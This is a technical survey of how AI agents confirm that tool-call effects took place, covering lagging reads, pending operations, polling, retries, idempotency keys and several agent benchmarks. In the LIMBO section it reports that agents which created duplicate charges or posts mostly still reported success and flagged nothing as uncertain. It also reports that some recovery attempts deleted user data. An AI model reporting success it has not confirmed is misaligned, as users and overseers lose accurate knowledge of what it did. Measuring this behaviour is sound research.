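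An agent can also miss an error when a page shows a change before the server has stored it. To make the page feel fast, an optimistic interface shows the change as soon as the user makes it, sends the request in the background, and should restore the old value if the server rejects it. An agent that takes a screenshot before the server replies will see the new address whether or not the server goes on to store it. The new address can also stay on the screen without ever being stored if the page handles the rejection badly, or if the connection drops and the page keeps the request in a queue.

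Some caches also accept a change first and write it to the database later, so a crash before that write can lose a change that a read-back has already confirmed. DAX avoids this by writing to the database first, but an agent that reads through DAX can still miss an error. In AWS's example, Alice updates a product through DAX, and Bob then changes the same product directly in the database. When Alice reads it again, DAX returns her value, although the database now has Bob's. An agent in Alice's position would wrongly conclude that its change was still in place.

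### Getting a current answer

The simplest remedy is a strongly consistent read. In DynamoDB, this means setting `ConsistentRead` to true, which also makes DAX pass the request to the database. The read may be slower, and it uses twice as much of the database's paid capacity. For an 8-kilobyte record, AWS's *DynamoDB read and write operations* lists two units instead of one. The extra cost matters for an application that makes millions of reads, but a single read-back by an agent probably costs far less than the model call that requests it. The agent can use this option only if its reading tool offers it. DAX does not store the result of a strongly consistent read, so other people who use the cache may still see the old record.

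An agent can check a change on a web page by reloading the page after the request finishes, or by querying the record through another tool. Reloading discards what an optimistic interface was displaying, but the server may still build the new page from a cache or a replica.

Version numbers let an agent tell an old copy from a failed write. Suppose the service returns version 18 when it accepts the new address, and includes a version number with every read:

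| Version in the read-back | Address in the read-back | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or lower | Old | The copy predates the write, so the agent should read again |
| 18 | New | The service stored the address |
| 18 | Old | The service accepted the request but did not change the address |
| 19 or higher | New | Someone has changed the record since, but the address is right |
| 19 or higher | Old | A later change may have reversed the update, so the agent should find out why before writing again |

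An agent that compared only addresses would treat all three "old" rows as the same failure. The method requires a service that returns ordered versions and a harness that keeps them between tool calls. Some services return only an opaque tag that changes with each version. If the tag matches the one from the write, the copy is the version that was written, but a mismatch does not show whether the copy is older or newer.

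If every available way of reading the data lags, the agent has to wait. Searching for a new Stripe customer after two minutes is more informative than searching ten times in the first five seconds. Elasticsearch can delay its reply to a write until the change is searchable, which makes the client wait for the next refresh. Refreshing more often shortens this wait but makes the index less efficient, according to Elastic.

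If a lag could still explain an old value, the result of the check is "unknown" rather than "failed". While the result is unknown, an agent can continue with work that does not depend on the update, but it should not send the confirmation email or create the customer a second time.

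## Effects that finish later or in another system

A strongly consistent read keeps an agent from seeing an outdated copy of the data, but it cannot show an effect that has not happened yet. Many services accept a request immediately and do the work minutes or days later, sometimes through another company's systems. If the agent checks before the work is done, an accurate read will show no effect.

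### Not visible yet or not done yet

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) describes a simulated card payment whose effect finishes later and in another system. Ten seconds into the simulation, a shop submits a capture, a request to collect money that the customer's bank has already approved. The capture settles at 300 seconds, but a fault drops the message that should have updated the payment processor's status record. The agent takes over at 120 seconds and has to decide whether to ship the goods.

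| Time | The payment | Processor's status record | Bank feed | Direct query of the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 seconds | No outcome yet | Submitted | Nothing | Unknown |
| 300 seconds | Settled | Submitted | Nothing | Settled |
| 360 seconds | Settled | Submitted | Payment listed | Settled |

At 121 seconds, the payment has no outcome yet, so the agent can only wait. The outcome exists from 300 seconds and appears in the bank feed a minute later, but the processor's record never changes from "submitted". An agent that reads only that record cannot tell a pending payment from a lost message.

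### Stages of a remote action

A remote action can pass through five stages, and each leaves different evidence. The deployment statuses below come from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and the payment stages largely follow Sharma's simulation.

| Stage | Email | Deployment of a website | Card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The first mail server replies "250 OK" | The reply contains the state "Accepted" and an address for checking progress | The customer's bank approves the amount |
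| Queued | The server's queue lists the message | The status has not yet changed to "Running" | The processor lists the capture as submitted |
| Executed | The recipient's mail server accepts the message | The status changes to "Running" and then "Succeeded" | The capture settles or fails |
| Delivered | The message is in the mailbox, which the sender usually cannot see | The website serves the new version | The money appears on the shop's bank statement |
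| Final | The time for a failure notice has passed | The trial period ends without a return to the old version | The time for the customer to dispute the payment has passed |

Under *SMTP*, the standard for sending email, a server that replies "250 OK" takes responsibility for delivering the message or passing it on (Klensin, 2008). If delivery fails later, the server has to send a failure notice (a bounce). A server that cannot reach the next one generally keeps trying for at least four or five days, so a bounce may arrive long after the agent has finished. Klensin also acknowledges that in practice servers may drop mail without notice, so the absence of a bounce does not prove delivery.

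A record can also appear before the effect it describes. Google's *Long-running operations*, a guideline for web service designers, recommends listing a new resource while the service is still creating it, with a field that marks it as not yet usable. In Sharma's simulation, the shop's ledger shows an entry as soon as the shop submits the capture. In both cases, a check that only looks for the record would pass too early, so the agent has to read the record's state.

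The postcondition should specify which stage must be complete before the next step can begin. The support agent can say that it sent a confirmation once the mail service has accepted it, but a shop that ships before the captured payment settles may lose the goods. Waiting for the last stage is often impractical, since a customer may dispute a payment weeks later.

### Operation identifiers, status endpoints and callbacks

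HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, has a status code for unfinished work. The reply 202 Accepted means that the service has taken the request but has not completed it. The HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor, describes this reply as "intentionally noncommittal", because the service may still refuse the request when it comes to process it. HTTP cannot send a second status code later, so the client has to find out the result in another way. Microsoft's *Asynchronous Request-Reply pattern* sets out a common exchange:

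1. The client sends a request. The service puts the work in a queue and returns 202 with the address of a status endpoint, which usually contains an identifier for the operation. It should also estimate when the work will finish.
2. The client polls the status endpoint, which means that it asks for the status repeatedly. While the work is pending, the endpoint returns 200 and a message such as "In progress".
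3. When the work is complete, the endpoint returns a completed status or redirects the client to the result. If the work fails, the client should find the error there.

These codes are easy to misread. The 200 in step 2 means only that the status request worked. Some services return 404 Not Found for a result that does not exist yet. Microsoft's sample code has a mode that holds the client's request open while it checks for the result at increasing intervals. If there is still no result after about two minutes, it returns 404, although the work may still be running.

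The *Tasks* extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, brings the same arrangement to agents. A tool's server can return a task ID instead of a result, along with a suggested polling interval and a time after which it may discard the task. The server must not return the ID until a status request for it would work, so if the ID is later reported as unknown, the client knows that the task isn't just too new. A task can have the status "completed" even if the tool call returned an error, so the agent also has to read the result. A request to cancel does not guarantee that the work will stop.

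Some model interfaces require a reply to every tool call before the conversation can continue. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a harness that returns an interim reply with the status "executing", leaves the tool running in the background and supplies the result later. If the agent instead has separate tools for submitting work and checking its status, it has to make more calls and decide when to make them.

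With a callback, the service contacts the client when the work finishes. The client needs an address that the service can reach, and a firewall may block access to it. MCP servers can instead push updates to clients that subscribe to a task, and Google lets clients pass an operation to a messaging service that delivers the result. A notification can still get lost, so the client should also schedule its own check. If the agent has already written its final message, the harness has to start it again before it can act on the notification.

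Agents also seem to do worse when results arrive while they are busy. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks in which a main agent keeps working while its subagents run. All nine completed fewer tasks when results arrived asynchronously than when the harness delivered them in batches (26.0% against 29.7% on average). The agents scored lowest on handling duplicate reports and failed subagents.

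### How often to poll

Frequent polling finds the result sooner but takes more calls. With a fixed interval of d seconds, the client notices the result d/2 seconds late on average and makes about T/d calls for a job that lasts T seconds. A client that doubles the interval after each call makes far fewer calls for long jobs. If the first interval is 5 seconds, the calls come at 5, 15, 35, 75, 155, 315 and 635 seconds.

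| Polling schedule | Work takes 12 seconds | Work takes 607 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 seconds | 3 calls, 3 seconds late | 122 calls, 3 seconds late |
| Every 60 seconds | 1 call, 48 seconds late | 11 calls, 53 seconds late |
| Doubling from 5 seconds | 2 calls, 3 seconds late | 7 calls, 28 seconds late |
| Doubling from 5 seconds, but never above 60 | 2 calls, 3 seconds late | 13 calls, 8 seconds late |

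Doubling the interval without a limit can delay detection of finished work. Work that takes 316 seconds finishes just after the sixth call, and the client doesn't detect this until the next call, 319 seconds later. A maximum interval of 60 seconds prevents this but requires a few more calls. If the service returns a suggested interval, the client should use that instead. The harness can also do the polling in ordinary code and show the model only the last reply, which keeps 121 copies of "In progress" out of its context.

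### When absence becomes evidence of failure

Suppose 2% of deployments fail without an error message, and the successful ones take between 3 and 30 minutes. Let F(t) be the share of successful deployments that have finished by time t. If the new version has not appeared by then, the calculation used earlier for old values after a write also gives the chance that the deployment has failed:

P(failed given absent) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − F(t)))

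| Time since the request | F(t) in this invented example | Chance that an absent deployment has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0 | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 0.50 | 4% |
| 20 minutes | 0.99 | 67% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 100% |

The deployment's absence after two minutes is no evidence that it failed, because a successful deployment would not have appeared by then either. A client timeout is also no evidence of failure, because it depends on the client's settings rather than on how long the work takes.

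A justified deadline is the time by which the effect would have to be visible if the request had worked. To set one, the agent takes the longest time the service could take to carry out the request and adds the visibility lag, which is the delay before a completed change shows up where the agent checks. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the maximum execution time a commit bound and require a trustworthy source for it. They warn that seeing no effect during a limited wait does not prove that the request has ended.

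If the provider gives no maximum completion time, the agent can use past completion times. In the example, the agent could reasonably tell the user after 20 minutes that the deployment is late, but that would be too early to declare failure, because a third of the deployments still missing at that point will succeed.

### Recording a pending effect

An agent that moves on to other work needs a record that brings it back to the pending effect. For a deployment, the record might read:

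```text
Operation:     op-4821, deploy version 2.7 of the shop's website
Accepted:      14:00
Last status:   running, at 14:06
Next check:    14:12, at the operation's status address
Deadline:      14:35 (provider's limit of 30 minutes, plus 5 for the cache)
Blocked:       email announcing the new version
At deadline:   check again; if still unknown, tell the user
```

The harness should save this record outside the model's context and start the agent again when the next check is due. The MCP extension recommends that clients save task IDs in durable storage so that they can resume polling after a crash. Saving the IDs matters more in the current version, which no longer has a method for listing tasks (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*). A client that loses an ID therefore cannot look it up in a list.

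Status records also expire. Google suggests keeping them for about 30 days after an operation completes, while the task in Vaswani's example has a lifetime of five minutes. If an agent returns later and finds no record, it should check for the effect directly, because a missing record does not show that the work failed.

A saved record is more reliable than the model's memory. *AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark with delayed tool replies, found that agents had particular trouble keeping track of tasks while waiting for results. If the agent has to stop, its record can go to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that this handoff include the requests already made, their known effects, what remains uncertain, the remaining work, the actions the person may take and the resources already used.

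### FinalityBench

FinalityBench measures how well agents act while an outcome is pending. Each of its 321 tasks concerns one order whose payment capture is pending. The agent can read the processor's status record, the ledger, the order system and the bank feed, but the messages that update them may arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. It can also wait or query the capture's status directly, but the query returns "unknown" until the capture has settled or failed. The agent has eight minutes to ship the goods before the customer cancels, and it cannot undo a shipment or a refund.

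Sharma scores each run by the shop's final financial position. The loss is the shortfall against a reference policy that knows in advance when and how the capture will end.

The tasks include 45 pairs of cases. When the agent decides, all four systems show the same information for both cases in a pair, apart from their identifiers, and the direct query returns "unknown" for both. One capture later settles and the other fails permanently, so the shop should eventually ship only in the first case. Because captures settle more often than they fail, an agent that always ships can score well on ordinary accuracy. Averaging the losses within each pair removes that advantage.

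Sharma ran nine hand-written policies five times on every task. The table shows five of them.

| Policy | Exactly right | Right in all five runs | Loss if the pair's capture settles | Loss if it fails | Average for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship once the ledger shows an entry | 65.7% | 32.7% | $113.07 | $393.99 | $253.53 |
| Follow the majority of the four systems | 33.5% | 16.2% | $342.04 | $0.00 | $171.02 |
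| Alternate between reading and deciding | 54.0% | 17.4% | $222.66 | $11.28 | $116.97 |
| Look again before any irreversible action | 53.5% | 17.4% | $222.66 | $11.28 | $116.97 |
| Wait until the direct query returns an outcome | 85.4% | 85.4% | $199.42 | $8.40 | $103.91 |

Among the eight policies that had no access to future information, the one that shipped early had the second-highest accuracy but the highest average loss on the pairs, slightly above that of random choice. Checking again before an irreversible action did not help, because reading the same copy at the same moment gives the same result.

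Waiting also costs money. The last policy got every task wrong when the outcome came after the shipping deadline, losing an average of $245.16 per task. These tasks almost certainly account for its $199.42 loss on the captures that settled, since it made no mistakes on the other types of task where the capture settled.

The pairs weight both outcomes equally, which favours waiting. Based on the figures in the table, shipping early would lose less on average if more than about 82% of such captures settled. Across all 321 tasks, however, waiting lost $31.37 per task and shipping early lost $163.61.

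Sharma also tested three language models on a smaller set of 86 runs:

| System | Exactly right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the direct query (hand-written policy) | 93.0% | $6.30 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.0% | $13.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.2% | $13.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.0% | $82.83 |

The models used the direct query in 99.6% of runs and took an irreversible action before the outcome existed in 0.4%. They were told that a submitted capture has no outcome until the processor produces one, but not which tool to use or that they should wait. On the pairs, they tended to be too cautious and lost sales on captures that later settled. All three models come from Google. Sharma could not evaluate two other models because they hit usage limits.

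Sharma verified for all five random seeds that the two members of a pair look the same at the moment of decision, but cautions that they may not stay the same. An agent that waits, reads the systems in a different order or repeats the capture might see a difference before either payment resolves. Waiting may also be the right first move for both.

The direct query also makes the problem easier than it often is in practice. The best policy ignores the four conflicting systems, so the scores do not measure how well an agent would weigh their evidence without a reliable query. Sharma chose plausible values for the delays and costs rather than measuring them in a real shop.

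### Effects that the agent cannot observe

Some effects never become visible to the agent, such as whether a person has read a message. *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017) defines a standard read receipt for email, which the sender can request and the recipient's mail program may return. The person may have read the message even if no receipt comes back. A receipt shows what the program did with the message, but the person may have closed it without reading it.

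The agent's report should go no further than its evidence:

| Evidence | What the agent can truthfully report |
|---|---|
| The mail service accepted the message | "I sent Maria the new date, and the mail service accepted the message." |
| No bounce after an hour | "I haven't received a failure notice so far, but one could still arrive." |
| A read receipt | "Maria's mail program reported that it had displayed the message." |
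| A reply that mentions the new date | "Maria has confirmed the new date." |

If the user asks the agent to make sure Maria knows about the new date, the mail service accepting the message does not show that she knows. The agent can ask Maria to reply, record the confirmation as pending and tell the user when it will check again. If she has not replied by then, the agent can report that she has not confirmed the date, but it does not know whether she read the message.

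## Retries that carry out an action twice

Suppose a billing agent sends a $49 charge, but the client times out before a reply arrives. Before trying again, the agent checks a complete, current list of charges. The first charge isn't on the list because it hasn't been created yet, so the agent sends a second one. Both go through, and the customer is charged twice.

| Time since the first request | The agent | The service |
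|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sends the charge | Puts the request in a queue |
| 30 seconds | Sees a timeout | Has not started |
| 35 seconds | Lists the charges and finds none | Has not started |
| 40 seconds | Sends the charge again | Carries out the new request |
| 45 seconds | Lists the charges, finds one and reports success | Holds one charge |
| 90 seconds | Has finished | Carries out the original request and now holds two charges |

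The original request is a late commit, meaning it takes effect after the client has stopped waiting. Both read-backs in the example were accurate. The charge did not exist at 35 seconds, but the agent took this to mean that it would never go through.

An idempotency key would have prevented the second charge. This is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out the request only once, even if it is sent again. If both requests had carried the same key, the service would have recognized the original at 90 seconds as a repeat and not charged the account again.

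### Running the same code again

An agent can also duplicate an action when the network works perfectly. Suppose it writes a script and uses it to import 40 invoices into an accounting system. It then tidies the code and reruns it, as it would a test, to confirm that it still works. The system now holds 80 invoices. A test normally leaves nothing behind, but this rerun repeats the import, so it breaks the rule from Mansoor and colleagues that a check must change nothing. The agent could instead count the invoices or try the new code on a copy of the data.

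Agents also rerun code that failed partway through. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing Python. One block of code might add a product to a cart, create an address and place an order. If the order fails, the product is already in the cart and the address already exists. Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 failed blocks with at least one write before the failing line. In 70.6% of them, the agent's rewritten code issued those writes again.

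Some of these repeats are harmless, so the researchers compared the databases before and after the recovery in a sample of 200 cases. They could confirm the partial execution and judge the outcome in 143. The recovery left lasting harm in 30 of these: the agent duplicated an effect in 20, deleted the user's data in 4, and made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product, in 6. After weighting the sample to represent all the failed blocks, they estimated the harmful share at 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Most of the runs used older or smaller models, and nearly all the confirmed cases involved one shopping app, so the rate may not hold for current agents. The study is useful because the failures arose naturally from the agents' own code, whereas most studies of retries inject failures.

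### LIMBO's services and faults

The largest study of this kind is Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026). An action is exactly-once if its required effect is neither skipped nor repeated. Li built LIMBO, a test environment that records every effect in a ledger hidden from the agent. The grader reads this ledger, so a charge that the agent made twice and then refunded still counts as a duplicate.

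LIMBO simulates six services, which handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database rows and software deployments. Only billing and one of the social platforms accept idempotency keys. Some lists and searches take two or three minutes to show new writes, and one social platform has no way to list posts. In a typical task, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. The agent can also wait, or ask a simulated operator who can see what happened and replies after 15 simulated minutes. Its final report has a field for operations whose outcome it does not know.

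Li injected twelve faults, several of which look identical to the agent:

| What the agent sees | What happened to the write |
|---|---|
| A timeout | It never ran; it ran but the reply got lost; it ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it; or it ran between 40 seconds and two hours after |
| HTTP 500, a general server error | It never ran, or it ran anyway |
| A timeout on a batch of rows | The service inserted only the first half |
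| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and it ran twice (redelivery) |
| An explicit error | It did not run, because of a brief interruption, a rate limit, a lasting outage or a renamed field |

The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, three production harnesses and one minimal harness. For a given task and fault, every model faced the same conditions.

### Why checking alone cannot guarantee exactly-once

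Li proves two propositions about these situations. The first concerns writes that have an effect every time they run and do not accept a key. No policy based only on checking can guarantee that such a write takes effect exactly once unless there is a limit on how long a request can stay in flight.

The proof compares two worlds in which the write times out. In one, the request is lost and will never run. In the other, it will run after a delay δ. Suppose a policy always completes the task within time T of the timeout in the world where the request is lost. It can do this only by sending the request again. Let λ be the visibility lag of the reads, and let δ be longer than T + λ. Every read returns the same result in both worlds until the original request runs and becomes visible, so the policy sends the request again in both. In the second world, the original request then runs as well, and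 the action is carried out twice.

Checking more carefully doesn't help, because a delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it takes effect, and by then the agent may have sent it again. An agent that never resends the request avoids the duplicate, but fails to complete the task whenever the request was lost. If the agent knows the longest time a request can be in flight, it can set a deadline, as for a pending deployment, and safely resend the request if the effect is still absent. Few services document such a limit.

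Li's second proposition is that an agent can get an action carried out exactly once by resending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. This requires a service that carries out the request for each key at most once and answers repeats with the original outcome. For a batch, the service must also resume where it stopped. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including the delayed original and anything the network delivers twice, so at most one takes effect, and the acknowledgement shows that at least one did.

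### What the agents did

The results differ by the same distinction. The table shows how often agents duplicated an effect in the minimal harness. The six frontier models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the two weaker models are MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Fault | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The write ran, but the acknowledgement got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
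| The write ran, but the service returned HTTP 500 | 8% | 47% |
| The write ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the write twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models handle a lost acknowledgement well because they read the state before they retry. This check fails when the original request is still pending. In one episode, after a LinkedIn post timed out, Claude Opus 5.5 listed the recent posts, published the announcement again, listed the posts once more and reported the task as completed. The original post then appeared, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. Redelivery is even harder to detect because the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check. Only an idempotency key on the original request prevents the duplicate.

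All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request created a duplicate, because they did not wait long enough. Nearly all of them were using reads that lag, and they waited for the documented lag, starting from when they received the error. For example, an email that leaves 90 seconds late and takes another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder is not visible until 210 seconds after the agent sent it, and the agents could not have known about the 90-second delay.

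Lagging reads also caused duplicates after a simple lost acknowledgement. Among agents that read the state before resending the request, 13.4% created a duplicate when reads lagged, compared with 0.8% when reads were strongly consistent.

Frontier models duplicated fewer writes when they could not check whether the first attempt had worked. When a write took effect despite an error, they duplicated it 13% of the time with no read-back, 28% with a strongly consistent read-back, and 31% with a lagging one. Without a read-back, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes, but when they had one, they usually trusted it. This comparison shows that a read-back can do harm if it stops an agent from asking someone who knows more. It does not show that services should remove their read paths, because it covers only one social platform and an operator who always knew the answer.

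Agents rarely mentioned the duplicates. In this part of the study, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. The agent reported success at the end of 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a reader of the report would have had no reason to check the account.

These rates apply only when a fault occurs, and the study does not measure how often late commits or redeliveries happen in real services. Every task also ended with a request to do each action exactly once, which made the agents more careful than usual. When Li removed that request for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits.

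### Waiting compared with keys

Li then changed the services so that every write accepted a key. Four models attached one in 98% of episodes without being told to, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for redelivery.

Another experiment compared keys with waiting. When an agent tried to repeat a timed-out write, the software around it waited for a set time after the original request, plus any visibility lag, and then checked before letting the repeat through. The table shows the share of late-commit episodes in which the write happened exactly once, and the average simulated time per episode.

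| Policy | Original runs after 90 seconds | Time | Original runs after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 min |
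| Every write accepts a key | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |

Waiting works better than a key when the delay is short and known. When the delay varies widely, even an hour's wait is less reliable than a key, and the key adds no delay. The percentages in the fourth column depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will miss requests that take longer.

These experiments show that a better model helps mainly with faults that a read-back can resolve. For those faults, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis could explain. For late commits and redelivery, they accounted for 8%, while the service's rules, such as whether it accepts keys, accounted for 81%.

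### The verify-before-retry wrapper

Mansoor and colleagues combine checking and keys in a wrapper around each tool call. The wrapper takes an action, a verifier for its postcondition, a key and a maximum number of rounds, and works as follows:

1. Send the action with the key.
2. Read the response. If it is a success, return success. If it is a definite failure, return failure.
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, wait for a time that depends on the round.
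4. Run the verifier on the current state.
5. If the postcondition holds, return success without sending anything.
6. If the answer is unknown, start another round from step 2, again without sending anything.
7. If the postcondition does not hold, send the action again with the same key and start another round.
8. If no rounds remain, return failure.

If the service ignores keys, the late commit can cause a duplicate action at step 7. Step 8 turns "unknown" into "failure", which may lead the caller to start the whole action again with a new key. The evaluation allowed one retry. Taken literally with a limit of one round, the published algorithm sends that retry and then returns "failure" without reading the reply. A safer version would read the last response and return "unknown" as a separate result.

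The evaluation consisted of 300 runs with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, in a simulator with two tasks and three levels of faults. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the service had received them. The wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% when the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% when it had to record an invoice. The success rate for the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. The comparison is biased toward the wrapper, because the agent without the wrapper was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

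A separate test on the customer task suggests that checking mattered more than retrying. An agent that retried blindly succeeded in about 58% of runs, the full wrapper in 72%, and a version that checked but never retried in 80%. Mansoor and colleagues treat the 72% and 80% results as comparable. Li also tested a wrapper of this kind in LIMBO, where it made almost no difference to frontier models that already checked before retrying. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the action exactly once in 77% of episodes, with or without the wrapper.

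Many client libraries retry failed requests automatically, without involving the model, and this can be worse than either. When Li imitated this with up to three retries and no keys, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the library had already repeated the write by the time the agent saw a response.

### Deciding whether a retry is justified

An unjustified retry can still turn out well. If the original request was lost, a blind retry does what the user wanted, and a benchmark that grades only the final state will count it as correct. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) grades the decision to retry instead. It counts a retry as justified in two situations: the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key will have no second effect, or the evidence shows that the original request has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later.

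In their test, a write has timed out and a read finds nothing. They apply the agent's decision to every situation that fits this evidence and count the effects:

| Decision | The original ended without an effect | The original is still running | The original ran, but the read is old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a different one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
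| Wait, or leave the outcome unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the original key gives one effect in every column. The instructions explained all of this to the models, but sometimes also displayed a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the original key in all 40 decisions under every description of the extra one. The choices of a third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, depended heavily on the label:

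| Description of the extra key | Used the original key | Used the wrong key | Did not retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

New wordings of each label gave similar results. The rates are weak evidence about agents at work, because they come from single decisions on four invented tasks with the models' reasoning switched off. The risk is still realistic, since an agent's context can easily contain keys from earlier operations. Counting duplicates is also not enough, because in the last row Luna created none but left almost half of the tasks unresolved when a safe retry was available.

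Zhu and colleagues apply a similar rule to whole workflows, in an approach they call evidence-guided recovery. Their software keeps a list of every state that fits the evidence so far. It blocks any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any of those states, however unlikely. A planner then looks several steps ahead and recommends one of the remaining actions, which may be to query, write, wait, undo a step or hand the task to a person. A task counts as certified complete only if every state on the list satisfies the goal.

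Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each attempted 29 cases with and without the planner's advice. They reached certified completion in 30 of 58 attempts with the advice and 9 of 58 without it. The software blocked unsafe actions in both versions, so the advice mainly helped the models find a permitted action that made progress. In the four attempts where an idempotency key had expired, the models succeeded every time with advice and never without it.

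The planning itself may be unnecessary. In a separate test without language models, simple rules such as "query first, then wait, then retry with a valid key" completed 28 of 37 cases. The planner also completed 28 but took almost 70 times as long to choose its actions. Both methods received a full list of possible states and future outcomes, which real services do not provide. These results suggest that an agent can get most of the benefit from a few fixed rules, as long as it knows what the service guarantees.

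### Preventing a duplicate and finding out what happened

An idempotency key can prevent a retry from repeating an action's effect without revealing whether the first attempt took effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this by crashing a harness at chosen moments and interfering with its messages. The full version of the harness saved a record of each action before sending it and used keys that the target service honoured. After a crash, it also queried the service to find out what had happened, a step called reconciliation.

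In 200 trials with a crash after the effect or a repeated request, simpler versions without these protections repeated the effect 117 times, while the full version never did. When Xu switched off only the reconciliation, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came just after the effect, the harness could not determine whether the action had happened. Removing the saved records also produced no duplicates, but the harness recovered correctly in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full version.

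This is consistent with Li's proof that a reused key is enough, because the harness in Xu's study did not follow the policy in the proof. When it found an unfinished action, it reported the outcome as unknown instead of sending the request again. Under Li's assumptions, a repeat with the same key would have returned the original outcome. Real services do not always meet those assumptions. If a request to the first version of Stripe's payment interface ends in HTTP 500, Stripe saves that error and returns it to every repeat with the same key. The key protects the customer from a second charge, but only reconciliation can establish whether the original request charged them. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that the original request may still have had effects, and tells developers to look up the payment and use event notifications to find out.

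Some writes don't need a key. One operation in Xu's tests moved a case to a new status only if the case was in the expected earlier status. Even the simplest harness never duplicated this change, because the target rejected the second request.

The full version processed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made saving fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu wrote both the harness and the target service, and the thousands of trials reuse 24 cases, so the clean counts show that the mechanisms work as designed, but not how reliable they would be in use.

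### How idempotency keys fail

The original request has to include a key. If an agent adds one only after a timeout, the service can't match the retry to the original. Leaving the key off the original request was the main cause of the late-commit duplicates that remained in LIMBO once every write accepted a key. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose original request had no key did. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout interface that requires a key in ordinary web requests but makes it optional in the version for agents that use MCP, even when the request is to complete a purchase.

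The service also has to support the key. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 12 workflows in which the acknowledgement of a write was lost. Blind retries created duplicates in 53.33% of trials. Attaching keys to every write reduced this only to 45.42%, because just three of the 12 services used them. In five workflows whose services did not use the key and had no other protection, all 400 trials ended with a duplicate. An agent should therefore check the service's documentation before relying on a key.

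A retry must use the same key as the original call. In LIMBO, two retries used a new key, for example the old one with "-retry1" added, and both created duplicates. Trofimov and Novikov saw the same problem when they asked gpt-oss-20b to label each operation with its own identifier. In a pilot of 17 episodes, 6 were harmful without identifiers and 5 with them. When the wrapper flagged a repeat of finished work, the model chose a new identifier. Client libraries can also cause this problem. Stripe's libraries can reuse a key within their own automatic retries, but a program that retries in a separate call, as an agent does when it repeats a tool call, has to save the key and supply it again.

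A harness could avoid relying on the model by computing the key from the content of the request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that do this and return the earlier result if the same key appears within 24 hours. However, this method can mistake a new, identical action for a retry. Trofimov and Novikov estimated that keys based on content would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 episodes, the same keys would have blocked writes that the task required, for example when an agent had emptied the cart and needed to add the same product again. Mansoor and colleagues include the approximate time in their key, which separates identical actions on different days. But a late retry may get a different key if the software recalculates it. It is safer for the harness to create one key for each intended action, save it before the first attempt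 and attach it to every retry, whatever key the model supplies.

Finally, the service must still have the key stored when the retry arrives. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says that Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, after which a request with the same key counts as new. In the second version of Stripe's interface, the limit is 30 days. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a limit of only 30 minutes.

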